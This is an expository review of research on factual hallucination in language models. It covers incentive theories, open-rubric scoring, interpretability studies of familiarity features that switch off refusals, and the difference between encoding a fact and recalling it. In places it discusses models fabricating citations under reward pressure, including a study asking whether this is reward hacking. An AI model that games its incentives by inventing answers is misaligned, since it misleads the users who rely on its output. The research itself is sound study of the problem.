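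Developers may have taught models to be especially wary of inventing identifiers, which would produce the same ordering for another reason. Comparing real papers with invented ones mostly avoids this problem, because the wariness should affect both. A faint memory of a real paper might hint at its field and period, which improves the odds of guessing the year by several points but hardly changes them for the DOI. Models should therefore abstain much more often on invented papers than on real ones when asked for the year, but only slightly more often when asked for the DOI. If models instead supplied DOIs for real papers about as freely as years, while declining to give either for invented papers, the chance of success could not be what determines whether they guess. The test would fail only if models declined nearly every DOI question, because there would be no difference to measure.

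Fan and colleagues report results by domain, not by template. They also have too few questions to settle the matter. If the 50 questions in each research group were split evenly among five templates, each template would have ten questions per group, and the margin of error on a comparison between the two gaps could reach 62 percentage points. With 100 questions per template in each group, the margin would be at most 20 points.

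### Telling the model the score

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests would change little as long as the benchmarks that developers care about most still reward guessing. They propose converting those benchmarks into "open-rubric" evaluations, in which the model is told how its answer will be scored. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point, an error might lose 3 and "I don't know" might earn zero. An equivalent version gives 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for an error. Either way, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Asking the same question with different penalties shows whether the model adjusts to the stakes.

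In a test of this idea, four models answered SimpleQA with and without a simple precaution. With the precaution, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. When the model was also told that errors carried no penalty, it had no reason to abstain, so it instead chose the better of its two answers. The table gives average scores without the precaution and then with it.

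| Model | Scoring not stated, errors cost 0 | Scoring stated, errors cost 0 | Scoring stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The precaution lowers every model's score on ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would leave it out. When the question includes the scoring rules, the precaution helps every model. Without the precaution, Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy when instructed to make its best guess, so it had evidently been declining some questions it could get right.

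With one exception, models in the experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so they do adjust their guessing to the penalty for errors. But when an error lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the precaution, and would have done better by declining every question. They answered too often even though the penalty was stated, which supports the view that models misjudge their own chances of being right. Repeating HalluHard's short questions with a stated penalty would show how far this applies to obscure items. If models still guessed about real paintings when an error lost 9 points, indifference to errors would be an unlikely explanation.

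Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics are limited in practice because users seldom say how confident they want a model to be. A model that behaves well when a question spells out the scoring may still guess in an ordinary conversation. They also did not tune the four models or equalise their costs, and they warn against reading the results as a controlled comparison.

### Objections to the theory

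In the most sweeping published criticism, *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that hallucination results from the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, rather than from incentives. A transformer always computes a next fragment of text and has no mechanism for withholding one, so in their view it has no choice between guessing and abstaining. Its probabilities reflect how often patterns occur in text and don't indicate whether the model has the relevant information. Where training data are sparse, it fills the gap with a plausible continuation. In their experiments, they added an external program, the Licensing Oracle, which checks each answer against a structured body of facts and forces an abstention when the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer.

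The argument about withholding output is weak, because "I don't know" is also text. GPT-5-mini gave a reply of this kind to 63.2% of SimpleQA questions and o4-mini to 2.6%, so training can greatly change how often models abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn abstention as one more pattern, but hold that it has no internal basis for abstaining at the right moment. In HalluHard, models declined to answer about invented items more often than about real ones, which is evidence against that claim. Their account also seems to predict the wrong order. If sparse data causes fabrication, models should fabricate most about items with no data at all, and Ackermann and Emanuilov list biographies of nonexistent scholars, alongside details about obscure entities, as typical products of the mechanism.

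The *Nature* paper does not cite this rebuttal, but the preprint had already answered the general charge that hallucination is inevitable. A system that had a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. That is a fair reply to a claim about all possible systems, but a weaker one to Ackermann and Emanuilov, whose remedy is also an external store of facts. The success of their oracle shows that an outside check is enough, but not that better training would fail.

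Naboulsi (2026) raises a narrower objection in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, that the theory gives two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, without separating them by experiment. The paper tries to supply that experiment, to complement the theory rather than correct it. The study put 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine to 12 openly available models, made up of a base model and three successive stages of post-training from each of three families. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third had no correct citation. The study measured the share of replies with at least one citation that was fabricated or did not support the claim.

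On the obscure real works, the estimated share rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the last stage of post-training. This is weaker evidence for incentives than it appears, because base models seldom cite anything, and a reply without citations can't contain a false one. In one family, only 5.3% of the base model's replies contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the finished model. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate should be strongest, but it was not detectably steeper than for famous ones. With 12 models, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size it was designed for. A second analysis with 15 models had an 83% chance and also found no such effect. Fabrication rose more slowly on unanswerable questions than on famous works, as HalluHard's result would suggest,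 although Naboulsi notes that rates already near their ceiling could produce the same pattern.

Changing the instructions had a clearer effect. When the question asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate in post-trained models rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect. Adding that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation lowered the share of replies with any citation from 66.6% to 31.9% across all 12 models. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven", because a model that merely follows instructions would also produce more citations on request, including false ones. To show that the reward causes the fabrication, researchers would have to change the reward during training. Neither Naboulsi nor Kalai and colleagues did this. They changed only the instructions they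 gave to models that had already been trained.

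## The view that a familiar name switches off refusal

Another explanation comes from interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a trained model. On this account, post-training makes a model decline questions by default, and a signal that the name in a question is familiar suppresses that default. The model then makes up an answer if the name is familiar but it lacks the facts. This can happen even if training doesn't reward guessing, as long as the signal responds to names the model has too little information about.

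### Finding and changing features

For every word or fragment of a word in a prompt, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that appear with a particular kind of content, such as the names of US states. To find them, they train a second network to rebuild the activations from a few patterns at a time, drawn from a very large set. They then read the passages where a pattern is strongest and label it by hand.

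Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their second network has 30 million features and stands in for part of the original model, which lets the team diagram how features strengthen or weaken one another on the way to an answer. Because the stand-in is an imperfect copy, they treat each diagram as a hypothesis. They test it by turning a group of features up or down in the original model while it processes the prompt, then checking whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

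The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are all successes, so they show that a mechanism exists in some cases but not how common it is.

### An athlete, a stranger and a researcher

The team asked Claude which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". Asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. But when the team removed the chat formatting and gave it only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". The model still tended to invent a sport after post-training, but the chat format suppressed this tendency.

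In the chat version of the Batkin question, two groups of features have opposing effects. One responds to the topic of sport and makes the model more likely to name a sport. The other, which the team labelled "can't answer", makes it more likely to apologise. Features that are active in almost any chat activate the "can't answer" group, which is why Lindsey and colleagues describe refusal as the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate that group further.

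Jordan's name activates features specific to Jordan, which activate others the team labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These "known" features suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model names a sport. When the team turned up the "known" features during the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they turned down the "known answer" features during the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

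The third example is the closest to HalluHard. When Claude was asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a member of the Anthropic team, it declined. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. Turning them down far enough in the Karpathy question produced a refusal, and turning them up in the Batson question produced an invented paper.

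These experiments support the idea that recognising Karpathy's name helped cause the error. They are weaker evidence about obscure subjects, because Karpathy is famous and has written widely read papers, so Claude may have learned their titles and failed to retrieve them. But Lindsey and colleagues also found that turning up the "unfamiliar name" features during the Jordan question did not cause a refusal, and that most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activity. They conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

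### Known and unknown entities

The idea of a recognition signal goes back to *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database, such as who directed a film. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

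They then searched for features that were active almost exclusively on one of the two classes, for all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The second feature could be detecting either unfamiliarity or odd wording. To check, the team ran the models on the real titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were again more active and the "known" features less active, although a few titles may have appeared in the training data.

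To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to the activations while the model runs. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined some of them without steering, and nearly all of them when the team turned up the "unknown" feature. Removing that feature's pattern from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could change individual answers. For example, the model declined a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when the team turned up the feature. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

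The features came from Gemma's base model, which was not trained to decline questions, yet they affected refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training built refusal on a familiarity signal that pretraining had already produced. They also found that the signal affects recall. Some of the model's components copy facts from the position of a name to the position where the answer begins, and turning up the "unknown" feature made them draw less on the name, even for known entities.

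### Strong steering and ordinary activity

Several groups have since steered refusals in other models. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used a direction in the activations that tracks how familiar a name is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) repeated the original experiment with the "unknown" feature on 400 new questions.

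| Study | Model | Questions | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and Li | Gemma 2 2B | Unknown entities | 33% | 79% |
| Brzezinka | Gemma-4-12B | Well-known entities | 24% | 100% |
| Brzezinka | Gemma-4-12B | Unknown entities | 73% | 0% |
| Kazei | Gemma 2 2B | Recent facts it had got wrong | 0% | 87% |
| Kazei | Qwen3-1.7B | Recent facts it had got wrong | 0% | 30% |

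At the strongest setting, every reply from Qwen3-1.7B began like a refusal, but about two thirds went on to give an answer. Steering also works on models that think before answering. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) paired questions about real novels and other entities with identical questions about invented ones, and used the average difference in activations to raise or lower abstention in Qwen3-4B. The same direction also affected how often the model declined ambiguous or harmful requests. Steering may therefore change how readily the model declines in general, as well as whether it treats a name as familiar.

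A feature can control a model's behaviour when researchers steer it strongly but have little effect when the model runs normally. The original steering added a pattern about twice as large as the activations. Che and Li set Gemma's "unknown" feature at the name only, to a value near the top of its natural range. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A value far outside the natural range raised it by 12 points.

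The researchers also swapped the "unknown" feature's natural values between 148 matched pairs of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma declined the unknown ones 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question reproduced 12% of that gap, and the reverse swap removed 7%. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero. A broader direction, the average difference between all activations for known and unknown entities, had more influence. In Gemma, neutralising it removed 61% of the gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding it reproduced 89%, but neutralising it removed only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

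Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) present a second challenge in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They trained a simple classifier on Gemma 2 2B's activations that distinguished real from invented entities without error, yet the model made up answers about roughly 70% of the invented ones. Pushing the activations along the average difference between invented and real entities made refusals rarer, and the direction that did produce refusals was almost perpendicular to the directions that detected invention. So the activations can encode that a name is unfamiliar without this affecting whether the model declines to answer. The single switch in the Claude diagrams is probably too simple, although Che and Li's broader directions suggest that familiarity influences refusals in some form.

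### Models that answer by default

Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default rather than declining, and that a recent date triggers its refusals. Kazei gave the model 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that had probably been in its training data, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. It got about two thirds of the obscure ones wrong and declined none. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year.

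Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. Meta describes a training stage that teaches Llama 3 to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

The Polish Bielik models are a more extreme case. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), they refused twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes, although a third of the athletes did not exist. The models' activations nonetheless distinguished invented from well-known athletes almost perfectly. Evidently, recognising an unfamiliar name rarely leads a model to refuse without post-training that connects the signal to a refusal.

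The default also varies among the models in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how widely language models recognise people's names. Refusals were frequent for groups of little-recognised people and close to zero for groups of people everyone knows, but some models never refused and always produced a confident biography. The recognition account would not explain fabrication by these models, because it can only apply to models that have learned to decline. HalluHard's models meet this condition, since they often abstained on invented items.

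### From recognition to HalluHard's pattern

The account can be put in the same terms as HalluHard's results. Let *r* be the share of questions on which recognition suppresses the refusal, and *c* the share of those that the model then answers correctly. The share of wrong answers is

*h* = *r*(1 − *c*).

Suppose recognition suppresses refusal for 20% of invented items, 70% of obscure ones and 98% of famous ones. If the model's attempted answers are correct for none of the invented items, 20% of the obscure ones and 95% of the famous ones, it will give wrong answers to 20%, 56% and about 5% of all the questions in each group. Errors peak on obscure items because recognition increases much more than knowledge does between invented and obscure items.

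Brzezinka provides some evidence that a model can recognize a name without knowing much about its subject. The study used 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, divided into tenths by Wikipedia page views, along with 240 invented names of similar length. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, a familiarity score computed from the activations separated real names from invented ones but hardly changed with popularity, so a writer whom few people look up scored almost as high as a famous one. But the share of Gemma's answers that were correct rose from zero in the least-viewed tenth to 25% in the most-viewed.

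The pattern isn't universal, since familiarity in the largest Bielik model rose steadily with popularity. The score may also detect signs that the made-up names were invented, rather than real familiarity. A bigger problem is that the score did not predict refusals in the cases HalluHard's explanation depends on. In a smaller set of athletes, it predicted very well which famous ones Gemma would decline to discuss, but it did little better than chance for obscure and invented ones.

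Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B also separates obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly. If larger models do the same, they have the information needed to decline obscure questions, and their failure to decline comes from how they use it. But the study counts the capital of Nauru as obscure, and that appears online far more often than a paper with six citations.

The account fits the art half of HalluHard's experiment more easily than the research half. A model could recognise the painter of "Surface 6" without knowing the work, much as Claude recognised Karpathy and named the wrong paper. The research questions usually give only a title, so recognition can explain those errors only if the title seems familiar or its subject matter is enough to trigger the signal. Ferrando and colleagues found that film and song titles can activate recognition features, but no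 published experiment appears to have tested whether the titles of rarely cited papers do too. Ferrando and colleagues also discarded entities about which a model knows one or two things, and these may be the most like HalluHard's obscure items.

### Where the account parts from guessing

In the guessing account, a model answers when its chance of being right seems high enough to justify the risk, while in the recognition account it answers when the name is familiar enough, whatever that chance is. The two accounts often make the same predictions because models tend to know more about familiar things, but their predictions differ when the same name appears in both an easy question and a hard one.

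HalluHard includes questions about a paper's year and its DOI. A model that weighs its chances of being right should answer the year question more often, while a model that relies only on how familiar the title is should decline both equally often.

Evidence from invented subjects suggests that the name alone doesn't determine whether a model answers. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about 3,000 made-up subjects and found that the rate of invented answers depended on the relation, meaning the kind of fact requested. The rate was higher for relations with greater linearity, which is roughly the degree to which one simple mathematical transformation can turn any subject into its answer. The link remained after controls for the length of the question and for how real or fictional the subjects' names sounded. This is evidence against a signal based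 on names alone, but it doesn't establish that the models were estimating their chances of being right. A relation may make some answer easy to produce, whether or not that answer is likely to be right. The "known answer" features in Claude might also depend partly on the question, which would make the two accounts more similar.

Instructions can also change how readily a model declines to answer. In the experiments with stated penalties, models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, even though the names in the questions stayed the same. This is consistent with the recognition account if the instruction strengthens the default refusal, so that a name has to be more familiar to override it. Similarly, post-training that rewards only accuracy could leave the default refusal weak. Both accounts would then be partly right, because rewards would set the strength of the refusal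 and recognition would determine which questions the model answers despite it.

The recognition account also suggests why errors about familiar names might be hard to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that draw on something a model associates with the subject, as the Karpathy answer did, from errors that do not. Models trained to decline 1,000 questions that had produced errors without an association declined only 28% of questions that led to association-based errors. Models trained directly on association-based errors still declined only 33% of new cases. The paper's explanation is that the activations behind these errors vary too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a common warning sign.

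The steering results above come from models with at most 12 billion parameters, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. HalluHard tested DeepSeek-V3.2, which is many times larger and has public weights, so researchers could measure its familiarity signals on HalluHard's own paper titles. If the recognition account is right, real titles the model answers wrongly will produce a stronger signal than real titles it declines, even when the model has no better chance of answering them correctly. Researchers could then raise or lower the signal within its natural range and check whether the refusals change.

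## The view that the fact is stored but not recalled

The guessing and recognition accounts both assume that the model lacks the fact it gets wrong. Calderon, Ben-David and three colleagues, from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, question that assumption in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They argue that the strongest models have stored nearly every fact in their test, and that most of the remaining errors are failures to retrieve one. They posted the paper in February 2026, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists it among its papers for that year. If the argument extends to little-known paintings and papers, the model may have learned enough about them in training but fail to recall it when asked.

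### Testing for a stored fact

One of the paper's examples asks which band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk. The answer is Oasis. A model that names another band may never have learned this (an empty shelf), or it may have the fact in its parameters but be unable to recall it for this question (a lost key). An ordinary benchmark marks the answer wrong in both cases. A model may even answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played but fail when asked who first played at the Boardwalk, which researchers call the reversal curse.

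Calderon and colleagues use "encoding" for having a fact in the parameters and "recall" for producing it when asked. They infer encoding from behaviour, because outsiders can't inspect the parameters of GPT-5 or Gemini 3. They take a passage from Wikipedia, cut it off just before the name, date or other detail that completes the fact, and have the model continue it. For Oasis, the passage would stop just before the name of the club. A second test keeps the passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question, since chat models sometimes continue a text sensibly without mentioning the fact. They count a fact as encoded if the model passes either test.

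The model counts as knowing the fact only if it correctly answers all four questions about it without the passage. Two questions follow the order of the Wikipedia text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). Each pair has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in conversational English.

The team collects eight answers to each question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades them. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the grade is

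*g* = *c*/(*c* + *i*),

and the model passes if *g* is above 0.5. Five right and three wrong is a pass, but four of each is a fail. Answers that are only partly right, or that don't attempt the question, are left out of the formula.

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: two for encoding, four for recall and four multiple-choice versions. The team collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 Google and OpenAI models, run with and without thinking. For each model, each fact then falls into one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

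| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
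| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. Of the facts still unknown with thinking, recall failures accounted for 72% for GPT-5.2 and 87% for Gemini 3 Pro. The range without thinking is 25–33% in the paper's introduction, but 26–34% in its results section and in Calderon and Yona's (2026) post on Google's research blog, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*

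Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger increases what it encodes but does not necessarily improve recall. They base this on the Gemma 3 family, in which encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But recall failures can rise because a larger model has encoded more facts that it could fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall rose from about 6% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 24%, 37% and finally 47% in the 27-billion-parameter one, so within this family larger models were better at both encoding and recall.

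### Popular and rare facts

The team measured a fact's popularity by the number of visits to the Wikipedia page it came from between February 2023 and June 2025. They compared facts from the least-visited fifth of pages with facts from the most-visited fifth.

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The other frontier models showed the same pattern, and their recall gaps often exceeded 25 points. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, whose recall gap was not much larger than their encoding gap.

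These percentages have different denominators, but combining them shows that Gemini 3 Pro failed on about 40% of all the rare facts and 16% of all the popular ones. Of this 24-percentage-point gap, 5 points come from facts the model had not encoded and 19 from facts it had encoded but could not recall. On this evidence, recall failures account for roughly four fifths of the disadvantage of rare facts.

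Like citation counts, page visits are only a rough guide to how often a fact occurs in training data. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a more direct measure to show stronger trends.

### What the scoring rules contribute

Part of the contrast between encoding and recall comes from how the team scores them. A model is counted as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but as knowing the fact only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose all six questions were equally hard, and a model had a 96% chance of passing each one for a popular fact and 89% for a rare fact, independently of the others. It would appear to have encoded 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the rare ones, but to know only 85% and 63%. The last two figures are close to Gemini 3 Pro's, even though recalling a fact in this example is no harder than completing a passage.

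Two wordings of a question test almost the same thing, so real results are not independent, and the scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which have the same answer as the passage. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and failed at least one for about 17%. Recall remains a real problem on this measure, but the failure rate is about half the roughly 35% found when GPT-5 also had to pass the reverse questions.

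The direction of a question may also matter for Fan and colleagues' research items. Reference lists usually put a paper's authors before its title, and the journal and DOI after it. The reversal curse would then make the authors harder to recall from the title than the journal or DOI. However, a paper's own web page normally puts the title first, which would weaken the effect.

Results on multiple-choice questions suggest that models often encode a fact in both directions. When GPT-5 had to produce the answer itself, it passed the reverse questions for only 74% of encoded facts. When models could choose from four options, nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the link is present but hard to use in one direction. But the options can make the answer easier to guess. One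 question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question itself rules out.

### Memory or inference from the passage

A model might complete a passage because it has encoded the fact, or because the passage makes the answer easy to work out. To guard against the second possibility, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose details that a reader could not guess from the preceding text, and kept only 12,031 of 33,709 candidates after further checks. They also switched thinking off during the encoding tests so that models could not work through the clues in writing. Finally, they tried a pass mark of 0.99, which in practice requires every gradable answer to be correct, and the frontier models still appeared to have encoded nearly all the facts.

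Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, passed the encoding test on only 14% of facts, so a basic command of English is not enough to complete the passages. But larger models have more background knowledge and can make better guesses. For example, the grading instructions include a passage about IgA vasculitis, an immune disease, from material that the team kept out of the benchmark. The passage explains that the disease can affect the kidneys and breaks off before naming what this leads to in a few cases. A model with general medical knowledge could supply the expected answer, chronic kidney disease, without having learned anything about IgA vasculitis. A passage about the Scottish band Love and Money is a better test because it stops before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson, which general knowledge would not provide.

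Inference would have to be very common to overturn the main result. Let *o* be the share of passages a model completes and *q* the share it would complete by inference alone if it had not encoded the fact. The share it has really encoded is then

*s* = (*o* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

If Gemini 3 Pro could infer half of the facts it had not encoded (*q* = 50%), its true encoding rate would be 96% instead of 98%. For rare facts, it would be 89% instead of 94.5%. The correction is large only if the model can infer most of the facts it has not encoded. If *q* were 80%, the rate for rare facts would drop to about 73%. Researchers could estimate *q* with passages about events after a model's training data ended, but Calderon and colleagues report no such control.

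### What thinking recovers

If a model has encoded a fact but can't recall it directly, more effort might help the model recall it. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. For facts they had not encoded, the paper gives the rate as 5–20% in one place and 5–15% in another. The best models had few unencoded facts. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40, and thinking produced the answers to about six of them.

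Thinking helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 21.4 points to 12.5.

Calderon and colleagues considered two other explanations for the improvement. One was that thinking might make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. But models trained to think also became more consistent, more often giving the right answer in nearly all their attempts. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only told to think step by step, found at least one right answer more often but were less often consistently right.

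The other possibility is that thinking lets a model work out an answer from related facts. A model might reason that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club, and that new bands often played there. The team considers this less likely because each question asks for a single fact without requiring multi-step reasoning. They acknowledge that the higher recovery rate for encoded facts doesn't rule it out, since a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

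Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on WikiProfile, investigated in *Thinking to Recall* how thinking helps with simple factual questions. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% with the model's own thinking. Some of the benefit evidently comes from the extra computation, whatever the text contains.

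The content of the thinking also helps. Without thinking, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. When the researchers gave it that list with the tenth king removed and switched thinking off, it again answered correctly. They call this factual priming, because related facts make the missing one easier to retrieve.

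Priming is risky when the related facts are invented. On the same questions, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of cases when every checkable fact in the thinking was true, and in 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably lead to both more false facts in the thinking and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. For a little-known painting, a model may have few true facts to list, so thinking could lead it towards a wrong answer.

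Training can also improve recall without adding facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), by Ma and Hewitt, reports that reasoning models do not produce their best reasoning by default when asked to recall facts. Telling them to think step by step helped, although they don't need that instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers also taught them to use their stored knowledge better. Both results support the distinction between storing a fact and being able to recall it.

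### From Wikipedia to a paper with six citations

WikiProfile's rare facts are much better documented than HalluHard's niche items. WikiProfile takes its facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers probably prioritise it in training. They also discarded any fact whose questions did not lead to one clear answer in a web search. They describe what remains as "relatively prominent facts" and warn that the findings may not generalise. Results from even the least-visited fifth of these pages are a poor guide to how models handle questions about the DOI of a paper with six citations or the dimensions of a painting in a local gallery.

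A newer benchmark appears to extend the result beyond Wikipedia, though the subjects of its questions didn't have to be obscure. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, wrote 1,094 questions from obscure web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. Each question has at least two documented answers that conflict. The three models with the most complete recall, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, gave no documented answer, or added a wrong one, on only 2–3% of questions. But Pan and colleagues kept a question only if independent authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, supported each answer. Their example asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which one source gives as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August.

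Evidence about more obscure facts counts against this view. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer them. For some questions, a model had to give a computer scientist's field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. Across 140 models, the average recognition rate was 59% for researchers with at least 10,000 citations and 7% for those with fewer than 100.

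Low recognition alone doesn't show that a fact is missing, because Li's scores, like those of most benchmarks, don't separate encoding from recall, and the average includes many small models. The effect of thinking is more informative. Thinking helped most in the third and fourth tiers and not at all in the seventh, the most obscure. If thinking mainly recovers encoded facts, as WikiProfile suggests, models have probably not encoded most of the facts in the seventh tier. But this tier consists of questions that even the strongest of the six models used for sorting got wrong, so it may include some encoded facts that are unusually hard to recall.

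Li also found that models can know a thing's name without knowing its other details. For institutions and places with Wikipedia pages in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Li suggests that each fact has to appear often enough in its own right. A model might therefore be familiar with a paper's title from reference lists that omit its DOI.

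A DOI also takes a lot of information to store. Li estimates that picking out one year from about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits. A DOI that ends in eight unpredictable digits would take about 27 bits for the digits alone.

Both accounts may therefore be right, at different degrees of obscurity. A frontier model has usually encoded a fact from a rarely visited Wikipedia page, but may need help to recall it. It has more likely encoded too little to give the DOI of a paper with six citations. HalluHard's questions, which ask for authors and journals as well as DOIs, may include both cases.

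Researchers could apply the encoding test to HalluHard's own items by giving a model a paper's reference entry up to the DOI, or a gallery's web page up to the painting's dimensions, and checking whether it continues correctly. As a comparison, they would also need entries for papers published after the model's training data ended, because some publishers build DOIs from a journal code and an article number that a model could partly work out. If models completed the older entries much more often than the newer ones, a failure to recall stored facts would be a plausible explanation for HalluHard's errors. If they rarely completed either, that would suggest the facts were not stored.

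### Wrong answers and abstentions

WikiProfile separates kinds of error, but it doesn't measure when a model abstains. The instructions tell the model to respond only with the answer, which discourages it from admitting ignorance. If it replies "I don't know" anyway, the grader labels the reply "other" and the scoring formula leaves it out. A model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would get the same perfect grade on that question as a model that was right all eight times. Calderon and colleagues say that replies they could not grade were rare, so the results mostly show what models get wrong when they try to answer.

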